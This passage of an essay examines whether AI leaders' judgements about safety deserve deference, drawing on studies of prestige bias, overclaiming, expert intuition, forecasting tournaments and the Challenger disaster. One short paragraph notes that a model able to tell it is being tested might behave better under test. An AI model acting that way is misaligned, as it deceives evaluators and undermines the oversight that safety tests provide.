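| Nobel laureate | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Early-career researcher | 65% | 10% |

The paper had roughly even odds of avoiding a recommendation to reject when it carried no name, and odds of better than three to one when it carried Smith's. His name also improved the ratings on all six questions the journal asked, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could check much of this in the paper itself. Reviewers with more citations were no less affected than the others.

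Huber and colleagues think a halo effect is the most likely explanation. Few of the reviewers can have been Smith's friends, and they couldn't have been trying to please him, because he would never learn who they were. But the study tested only one paper by one pair of authors. The penalty for being unknown is also less certain than the bonus for being famous. Another group of reviewers agreed to review the paper despite seeing Inoua's name in the invitation, and they were more lenient. Once Huber and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer show that Inoua would do better with his name removed.

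A much larger experiment found almost no effect of an author's university on how scientists rated their work. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports how 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to public health, each rated one abstract (a paper's opening summary). The researchers varied whether the author worked at an elite American university such as Harvard or Stanford, a less prestigious American one, or a less prestigious one abroad. On a scale from 4 to 20, the analysis ruled out average differences of more than about 0.3 points. Of 36 comparisons within single fields, only two were statistically significant, and in one of those the political scientists preferred the less prestigious university.

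Differences between the experiments may explain their different results. Huber and colleagues varied how famous a person was, while the larger experiment varied an employer and a country. A Nobel Prize is much stronger evidence of a person's ability than a job at Harvard is. The scientists in the larger experiment also read only a summary, in an online survey where nothing depended on their answer. Few of those invited took part, and the scientists most impressed by prestige may have declined.

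Evidence from real decisions falls in between. At one computing conference, each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. According to *The present and future of peer review*, those who saw names were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, studied a policy that let authors hide their names. Acceptance fell by 4.6 per cent for authors with middling prestige and by 2.2 per cent for the most prestigious, though the second drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the policy was voluntary, many famous authors may have kept their names on, so these figures probably understate how much a name helps.

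*Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are scarce, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on whose name readers see and what they have to decide. A Nobel laureate who founded an AI company is more like Smith than like an unknown scientist at Harvard, so the larger experiment gives little reassurance about how people respond to AI's most famous figures. It is more relevant to an unsigned report from a respected company, although the conference result suggests that a company's name can matter too.

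### Is it bias, or a sensible inference?

A defender of the reviewers could say they were right to take Smith's name into account. Reviewers rarely rerun the analysis, so they have to trust that the authors handled the data properly. If Nobel laureates make fewer hidden mistakes, the name is evidence about the parts of the paper that reviewers can't see.

Huber and colleagues' experiment shows that Smith's name made a large difference to how reviewers judged the paper. It can't fully settle how much of that difference was deserved, because nobody knows how good the paper really was. Perhaps the reviewers who saw the name judged it about right and the others were too harsh.

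There are two reasons to doubt that the whole difference was sensible. First, Smith's name improved ratings even of things that reviewers could see, such as the figures and tables, where they had much less need to guess. Second, to justify the gap, laureates' papers would have to be much sounder than *equally good-looking* papers by other people. Writing better papers on average would not be enough, since someone who has read the paper should be able to see much of that quality.

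Academic standing does not always predict good work. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* covers five projects in which many psychology laboratories repeated the same experiment, 100 repetitions in all. Overall, researchers' eminence was unrelated to the size of the effects they obtained, although the more eminent should have obtained larger effects if they were more skilled at finding real ones. In one project, the more experienced researchers did come closer to the combined result, which was no effect. But repeating someone else's experiment leaves less room for skill than designing your own, so eminence may matter more in other research.

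A better experiment would separate bias from inference by measuring how well an author's fame predicts whether a paper will hold up. Researchers could collect papers that reviewers had rated equally good without seeing names, then check years later which had held up. Suppose 70 per cent of the famous authors' papers held up, against 60 per cent of the others. A reviewer would be justified in being ten percentage points more confident about a famous author's paper. If seeing the name made reviewers 25 points more confident, the other 15 would be bias.

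The researchers could also plant errors and test whether reviewers find fewer of them under a famous name. A name can reasonably change how likely we think it is that a paper contains a mistake we haven't found, but it shouldn't stop us from seeing a mistake on the page. If it did, it would be making reviewers worse at their job. They might read a laureate's paper less carefully, which could be a sensible use of time for a reviewer with many papers to read, but is dangerous for someone checking whether an AI system is safe.

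The same design would work for AI. Researchers could write safety reports about invented models and put a serious flaw in half of them, such as a test that left out a well-known method of attack. They would attribute each report at random to a leading AI company, an unknown company or no company, and count how many evaluators found the flaw. They would have to invent the models because a real system card contains so many details that an expert could guess whose it was. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their paper off the internet until they had finished.

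Even if the reviewers were right to consider Smith's name, their reasons would only partly apply to AI leaders. Smith won his prize in economics and the paper was about finance, so his past success was close to the work under review. An AI leader's success in building is less closely connected to a claim about terrorists or acceptable risk, so the same fame should count for less when judging one.

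### How people judge AI scientists

The polls described earlier show that people have little trust in AI leaders on safety. Most people know how quickly the technology has advanced, so if the halo were the main influence on public opinion, that trust would presumably be high.

*Public Perceives AI Scientists As Less Prudent Than Climate Scientists* (2025) describes a national American survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The survey covered credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefits to society. Respondents viewed AI science and its scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The researchers had expected opinions to improve between 2024 and 2025 as people became more familiar with AI, but TUN's *AI Perceived More Negatively Than Climate or General Science, Study Finds* reports no significant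 improvement.

The survey asked about AI scientists, not all of whom lead companies, but prudence is close to what matters here. Many Americans evidently don't assume that people who are good at making AI are careful with it. The halo effect could still be present, because the survey measured only overall opinion. A person could give an AI leader too much credit for success and still have a low opinion of the leader because they think the leader is reckless or has too much money at stake.

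To separate the halo from the rest of that total, researchers would need to show people the same safety statement, randomly attributed to different speakers. Comparing only a famous builder with an unknown engineer would not be enough, because the builder probably also has more to gain from being believed. Adding a famous builder who has left the industry and a safety specialist who has never built a large model would help. If people believed the retired builder more than the specialist on a question such as how terrorists behave, that would be hard to explain except by a halo.

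A halo may also matter more among investors, officials and employees than among the general public. In the peer-review experiment, Smith's name in the invitation made researchers more willing to review the paper, especially those with more citations. Huber and colleagues suggest that these researchers were more likely to recognise his name. The people who know most about an AI leader's achievements may likewise be the most inclined to give too much credit for them, and they include many of the people who decide what happens to the technology.

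### Do successful people overrate themselves?

Leaders can also overestimate how much their own success proves. They will then sound more certain about safety than they should, and listeners who treat confidence as a sign of knowledge will make a second mistake in addition to the halo effect.

Psychologists call it *overclaiming* when people say they know about things that don't exist. *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments on this by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning. They asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance in general and about 15 financial terms, three of which, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were invented. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more likely they were to claim knowledge of the invented terms. The abstract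 of the researchers' paper, *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, reports that this held regardless of how much people really knew. In another experiment, self-declared experts overclaimed even after a warning that some of the terms were made up.

Feeling like an expert appears to cause some of this. The psychologists gave one group an easy quiz about famous American cities, another a hard quiz about obscure places, and a third no quiz. People who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about American geography, and were then more likely to say they knew of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

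The danger of overclaiming comes from feeling more expert than you are. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that people who actually know more about a subject are less likely to overclaim. According to the newsletter of the journal that published the paper (OBHDP, 2024), this protection is modest and appeared when the psychologists combined 17 of their own studies.

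AI leaders have real expertise in building models, which should make them better at noticing what they don't know about it. Whether this helps them on safety depends partly on whether they see safety as part of the same field. Atir and colleagues found that people who felt expert in a field such as biology claimed to know more than they did specifically within that field. A leader who regards biological weapons as somebody else's speciality may therefore be suitably modest about them, but one who regards the whole subject as "AI" could feel as expert about its dangers as about its training, just as the easy quiz about famous cities made people feel that they knew geography in general.

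None of these experiments tested AI leaders, and claiming to recognise an invented term is a much smaller error than misjudging a catastrophe. But the results are relevant to surveys that ask AI researchers whether they know ideas from safety research, as Field's did. Some respondents may have overclaimed, so they could know less than the survey suggests. Adding a few invented terms to the list would be an easy way to check.

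People who feel expert may also become less willing to listen. In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) propose the *earned dogmatism* hypothesis, which holds that social norms entitle experts to be fairly dogmatic, so people who feel like experts feel free to stop considering other views. This can be harmless within a person's own field, since an experienced engineer doesn't need to reconsider every beginner's objection. But people may keep the habit when they move to a question that their experience doesn't cover. If the hypothesis is right, audiences are partly responsible, because they accept flat assertions from a famous builder that they would ask anyone else to justify.

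## What kind of track record shows good judgement of risk?

Experts can sound certain whether or not they know the answer, so an outsider can't use their confidence to decide whose judgement of danger to trust. A record of their past judgements might help, but only on subjects where experience can teach people to judge well.

### When experience makes people better judges

Daniel Kahneman studied the mistakes that experts make, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions in seconds, often without being able to explain how. The two psychologists seemed likely to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Learning them takes long practice and timely, clear feedback about whether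 a judgement was right.

Collins, in *Expertise*, describes a regular environment as one with a stable link between the cues an expert notices and what happens next. Fires in similar buildings tend to spread in similar ways, so a firefighter can learn to predict how they will spread. Someone who has played roulette for 30 years has had immediate, clear feedback on every bet and still can't predict the next number. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

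Both conditions matter when an engineer asks people to defer to her intuition. If she proves that a piece of code can't leak data, other people can check the proof and ignore her history. Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and often don't know where their skill ends. That warning applies well to a brilliant engineer who is asked about terrorism.

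Experience can also make people's judgement worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment *wicked* if it tends to teach the wrong lessons. His best example, taken from the physician Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for spotting which hospital patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his predictions.

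An AI company could learn the wrong lessons in a less dramatic way. Suppose it withholds every model its leaders think is dangerous and releases the rest. It may discover that a released model was more dangerous than they thought, but it will never discover that a withheld model would have been harmless, so its leaders can't learn whether they worry too much.

### Weather forecasters, physicians and political experts

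Weather forecasters come close to meeting both conditions. In the United States they have published probabilities of rain since 1965, and they find out within a day or so whether it rained. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler analysed forecasts from Chicago in the 1970s and found that when forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rained about 30 per cent of the time. The match was similarly close at most other probabilities.

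Physicians did much worse in a study that Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published in 1981. Physicians at a clinic examined patients with a cough and estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia, and X-rays then showed who had it. When they put the chance at nearly 90 per cent, only about 20 per cent of the patients had pneumonia. Doctors often never hear what happened to the patients they send home, so they have less opportunity to correct this sort of error than weather forecasters, who soon see whether it rained.

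A kinder explanation is that the physicians may have stated higher probabilities because missing a case of pneumonia is far worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be terrible may call it likely when they mean that it is worth guarding against, and a chief executive who is keen to release a model may understate the probability.

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what "expert" could mean. Over the next two decades he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

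On average, the experts' forecasts were little more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region than about regions outside their specialty. The experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less well-known colleagues.

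Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions forecast better than those who explained everything with one big idea. He later ran forecasting tournaments and identified *superforecasters*, ordinary people with an unusually accurate record on questions about world events. Political forecasting therefore involves skill as well as luck. But these tournaments asked precise questions that resolved within about a year, which gave forecasters much better feedback than most pundits get.

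### Where AI safety gives useful feedback

Some safety claims meet the conditions better than others. People who measure what a model can do get quick feedback, because users soon find out whether it can write working code. Safety tests meet the conditions less well. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, testers could run thousands of tests without learning to predict how it will behave in use. They need a record of comparing test results with what happened once people used the model.

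People who attack safeguards get better feedback than people who design them. An attacker learns within minutes whether an attempt worked. The designer hears about a failure only when the company detects it or an attacker reports it, and criminals are unlikely to do so. Attackers also change their methods as safeguards improve, so lessons from last year's attacks may be out of date. This suggests giving more weight to the judgement of people who have often broken safeguards than to that of people who have only built them.

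Someone who predicts next year's test scores has years of data to learn from and will soon know the result, but there are no past cases of civilisations building superhuman AI from which to estimate how often they survive. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk forecasting as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", so forecasters also lack early signs that reliably point to the eventual result.

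Feedback may not be able to correct an executive's judgements of acceptable risk, since she won't learn from any event how much danger she was entitled to impose on other people. Long practice at such decisions could make her quicker and more comfortable without improving her judgement.

Outsiders can count how many definite promises a company has kept. The regularity condition is difficult to meet here, because a company that has kept ten easy promises may still break one that is hard to keep. The most useful record is of promises that the company had a strong reason to break when they came due.

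For most safety claims, a track record that shows good judgement of risk is possible, but someone has to build it deliberately. For forecasts of catastrophe, researchers have studied whether a record on easier questions can be used instead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about threats to humanity's survival by 2100. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments.

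Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the result soon.

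That suspicion is reasonable, but an honest forecaster could produce the same pattern. Someone who believed in 2022 that AI would become dangerous only once it was more capable than people, and that this would take decades, should have given low probabilities of disaster in the 2020s and high ones later in the century.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* includes the average probability that each group had given to what AI later achieved.

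| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more so. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast and score the averages, the specialists get a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. But anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong, so these are not really four separate failures.

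Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason is that the superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The specialists' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was about 60 times the actual amount, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their AI forecasts may therefore have been better partly because they were optimistic about technology in general.

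Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public but failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Pooling seems to help in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts were generally well calibrated but biased in some highly consequential areas.

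### Does short-run accuracy tell us whom to believe about 2100?

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. The organisers had hoped these questions would show whose views about humanity's survival deserved more trust, but the accuracy scores alone give no reason to side with either the pessimists or the optimists.

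The tournament compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run opinions. Nobody will know their long-run accuracy for decades, so the result doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for judging long-run risk. Suppose the best estimate of some risk, given all the evidence, is 3 per cent. Good forecasters give estimates from 2 to 4 per cent, while poor ones range from 0.1 to 20 per cent, half of them too high and half too low. The typical good forecaster and the typical poor one could then give the same estimate, and the correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run opinion could be zero, even though the good forecasters are much closer to the right answer.

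The tournament could also have missed a modest correlation. With 169 people, chance can easily move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill only roughly. If scores on them correlate at 0.5 with real forecasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and opinion would show up as 0.15. The differences in skill were probably also small, since the organisers had chosen everyone for their knowledge or their record.

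The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, when researchers will be able to check whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight. That won't settle anything about 2100, but it would be the first evidence of how quickly forecasting skill fades over longer periods. Researchers now have a similar problem with AI. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to unusual ones.

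### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched a larger project on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for forecasts, and will continue until 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the experts as computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. Of the 76 from industry, 20 worked for one of five leading companies.

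In the first three rounds, people who build AI and economists who watch from outside mostly made similar predictions. The institute compared the expert groups with one another on every relevant question, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The panel included so few staff from leading companies that a real difference between them and other experts could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that working in the industry helps people foresee what others can't.

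It is also easy to misread what the panel thinks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. The two figures can be very different. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 23 per cent likely, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't, should answer 36 per cent (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). The institute corrected its wording, but some panellists had probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had.

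AI has overtaken many of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed, although a reader noted that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15. The following spring the panel forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

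Formal accuracy scores for each group will have to wait until more questions resolve, but Todd (2026), one of the panellists, made an informal comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Looking back over 18 months, he judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His most striking example is mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

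Todd's ranking is useful, but it is based on a short period in which AI progress sped up, so anyone who habitually predicted rapid change would have looked skilful. Some forecasters have done well without being leading figures in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, many of whom feared terrible consequences from AI. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly close to the actual results.

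These results all concern capability, but they matter for safety because the speed of progress affects how much danger people should expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 2 per cent if progress by 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. A forecaster who keeps underestimating AI's progress may therefore be underestimating the danger too. Someone who foresaw the progress deserves credit for judging one part of the risk well, but both estimates also depend on how well people will control AI and respond to early accidents, which benchmark scores don't measure.

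Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, describes a forecasting record that was good on some subjects and poor on others. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that these areas will increasingly decide how AI turns out, so a reputation for forecasting AI's capabilities is becoming less useful.

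Some of LEAP's questions could eventually build a record on safety. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Another question is when the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of a model on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A forecaster who had expected something similar gets no credit, which is frustrating but better than letting forecasters decide afterwards what they meant.

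### How to audit a record fairly

Few AI leaders have answered questions like these under controlled conditions, so outsiders who want to judge them have to piece together a record from old essays and interviews. This is easy to do unfairly, as an attempt to audit a prominent critic of AI development shows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has done as much as anyone to develop and spread the idea that AI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he thought this was almost certain. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) looks at his older predictions and argues that people shouldn't defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

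Garfinkel found two fairly clear misses in Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected extremely powerful nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using a deep insight and little computing power to write an AI that rewrites itself and rapidly becomes far more capable. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also accused him of treating incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, which counts as a miss only if you share Garfinkel's opinion of those arguments.

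Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also gave about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. He thought selecting failures was fair when the person is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes.

But selected failures can't show how often someone fails. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 predictions at 80 per cent confidence will get about 20 of them wrong, and a critic could write a damning article by listing only those. Garfinkel's examples are better evidence for his narrower claim that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident about dramatic predictions, because several of them are predictions of that kind. But to judge even that claim, we would need to know how many dramatic predictions Yudkowsky made in total.

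In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that most people who are safe from such a post are safe because they have never made a big claim. His point is a good reason to compare forecasters with others who answered the same question at the same time. Hanson, for example, was closer to the truth about computing power and data, but he praised the CYC project, which now looks like a dead end.

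Ngo also thought that deferring to someone like Yudkowsky is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously. He accepted that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, and would correct for that while still giving his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel didn't deny that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but replied that this is a different merit from having unusually reliable probabilities.

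Which merit matters more depends on what you are trying to do. A researcher looking for a new problem to work on can benefit from an original thinker whose risk estimates are far too high. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, pointed out that funders need good estimates as well. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50 per cent. Ngo answered that funders shouldn't plug one person's probabilities into a calculation like this, and should instead ask how well that person's past advice would have worked out. He thought Yudkowsky's advice to start work on AI safety early had been good. Shah agreed that this would be a better test in principle but thought it much harder to carry out, since few people's advice has had a clear result.

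Ngo pointed out that people mean different things when they state a probability. Some report what their own arguments suggest, while others first adjust towards what their colleagues think. Those who adjust will usually look better calibrated, even if they have only averaged other people's opinions. An auditor should find out which kind of probability a person gave before comparing it with anyone else's.

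The same distinctions apply to people who build AI. A scientist who realised early that larger models would keep getting better has shown originality, and their ideas about danger deserve a hearing. Before outsiders rely on that scientist's estimate that some risk is 2 per cent, they need a list of the scientist's earlier risk estimates, with dates and outcomes. Whoever compiles the list should decide in advance which predictions to include, such as every dated one in the scientist's essays and interviews over five years, and should invite the scientist to correct the list before it is published.

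## What does a record without a disaster prove?

AI leaders rarely have a dated list of past risk estimates, but they can point out that none of the many models they have released has caused a catastrophe. Surgeons who have never lost a patient and airlines that have never had a fatal crash can make the same argument. Statisticians have worked out how strong this kind of evidence is.

### The limit that a clean record sets

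Suppose every trial (a flight, an operation, a release) has the same unknown chance *p* of disaster, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* safe trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have made *n* safe trials less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

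For long records this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting no deaths from keyhole operations, but only for more than 30 patients, and shorter records need the exact formula.

| Trials without a disaster | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
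|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The Space Shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Those flights alone could not rule out a nearly 12 per cent chance of losing the next flight. To support a risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 from its flight record, NASA would have needed about 300,000 successes, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

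*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, explains that if the true failure rate were above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the limit. To work out that chance, you also need to judge how likely each possible rate was before the trials began.

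The limit isn't a best guess either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new dye for medical scans that 167 patients have taken without a serious reaction. The limit on its risk is 1.8 per cent, 12 times the old dye's known risk of 0.15 per cent. But suppose a doctor expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95 per cent sure that its risk was below 0.75 per cent. After seeing the results for the 167 patients, the doctor should put the risk at about 0.02 per cent.

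An AI leader can therefore reasonably think that the risk is far below the lowest level that the clean record rules out. But most of that confidence has to come from what the leader knew beforehand, and listeners can ask what that was. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the conclusion is so sensitive to prior assumptions that careless ones can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning".

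### What NASA's managers believed about the Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

The 24 successful flights were little evidence for either figure over the other. A run like that was 79 per cent likely if the engineers were right and almost certain if the managers were. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should have ended up only 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure. The loss of the 25th flight was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in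 68.

Better evidence was available before the accident. The range safety official had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials had a point that engineers take more care over a crewed rocket, but they had no evidence that the extra care made it hundreds of times safer.

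Estimates of the failure risk of the Shuttle's main engines also varied. Managers again said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. This variation matters for deference to builders because Rocketdyne's engineers were about 33 times more optimistic than their customer's. Rocketdyne's engineers may have been right, since the engines never destroyed a Shuttle, but 135 flights are too few to rule out any of the four estimates.

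### How damage came to look like a safety margin

Challenger's boosters had rubber seals called O-rings, which were meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. On several earlier flights, gas had eroded the seals or leaked past them. The designers had not expected any erosion, but those flights ended safely, and officials cited them as evidence that the next one would too.

In one case the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to hold three times its expected load in case of extra weight or flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the *expected* load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Nobody understood why erosion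 was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could say that it would stop at a third.

The cold also made the 25th flight unlike the others. According to The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen," why didn't anyone stop it?*, a booster engineer urged NASA the day before not to launch, because the Shuttle had been standing in 20°F (−7°C) weather, far colder than the boosters' design allowed. Even a much longer record of warm-weather launches would have been poor evidence about whether the Shuttle could launch safely in freezing weather.

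The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch, called this pattern the *normalisation of deviance*. People see something that breaks their own standard, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually start treating it as normal. People can also change the standard itself. Feynman found that America's aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in the Shuttle's engines, some people at NASA proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Judging a system's clean record therefore requires knowing what would have counted as a failure, and whether that definition has changed.

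### Near misses

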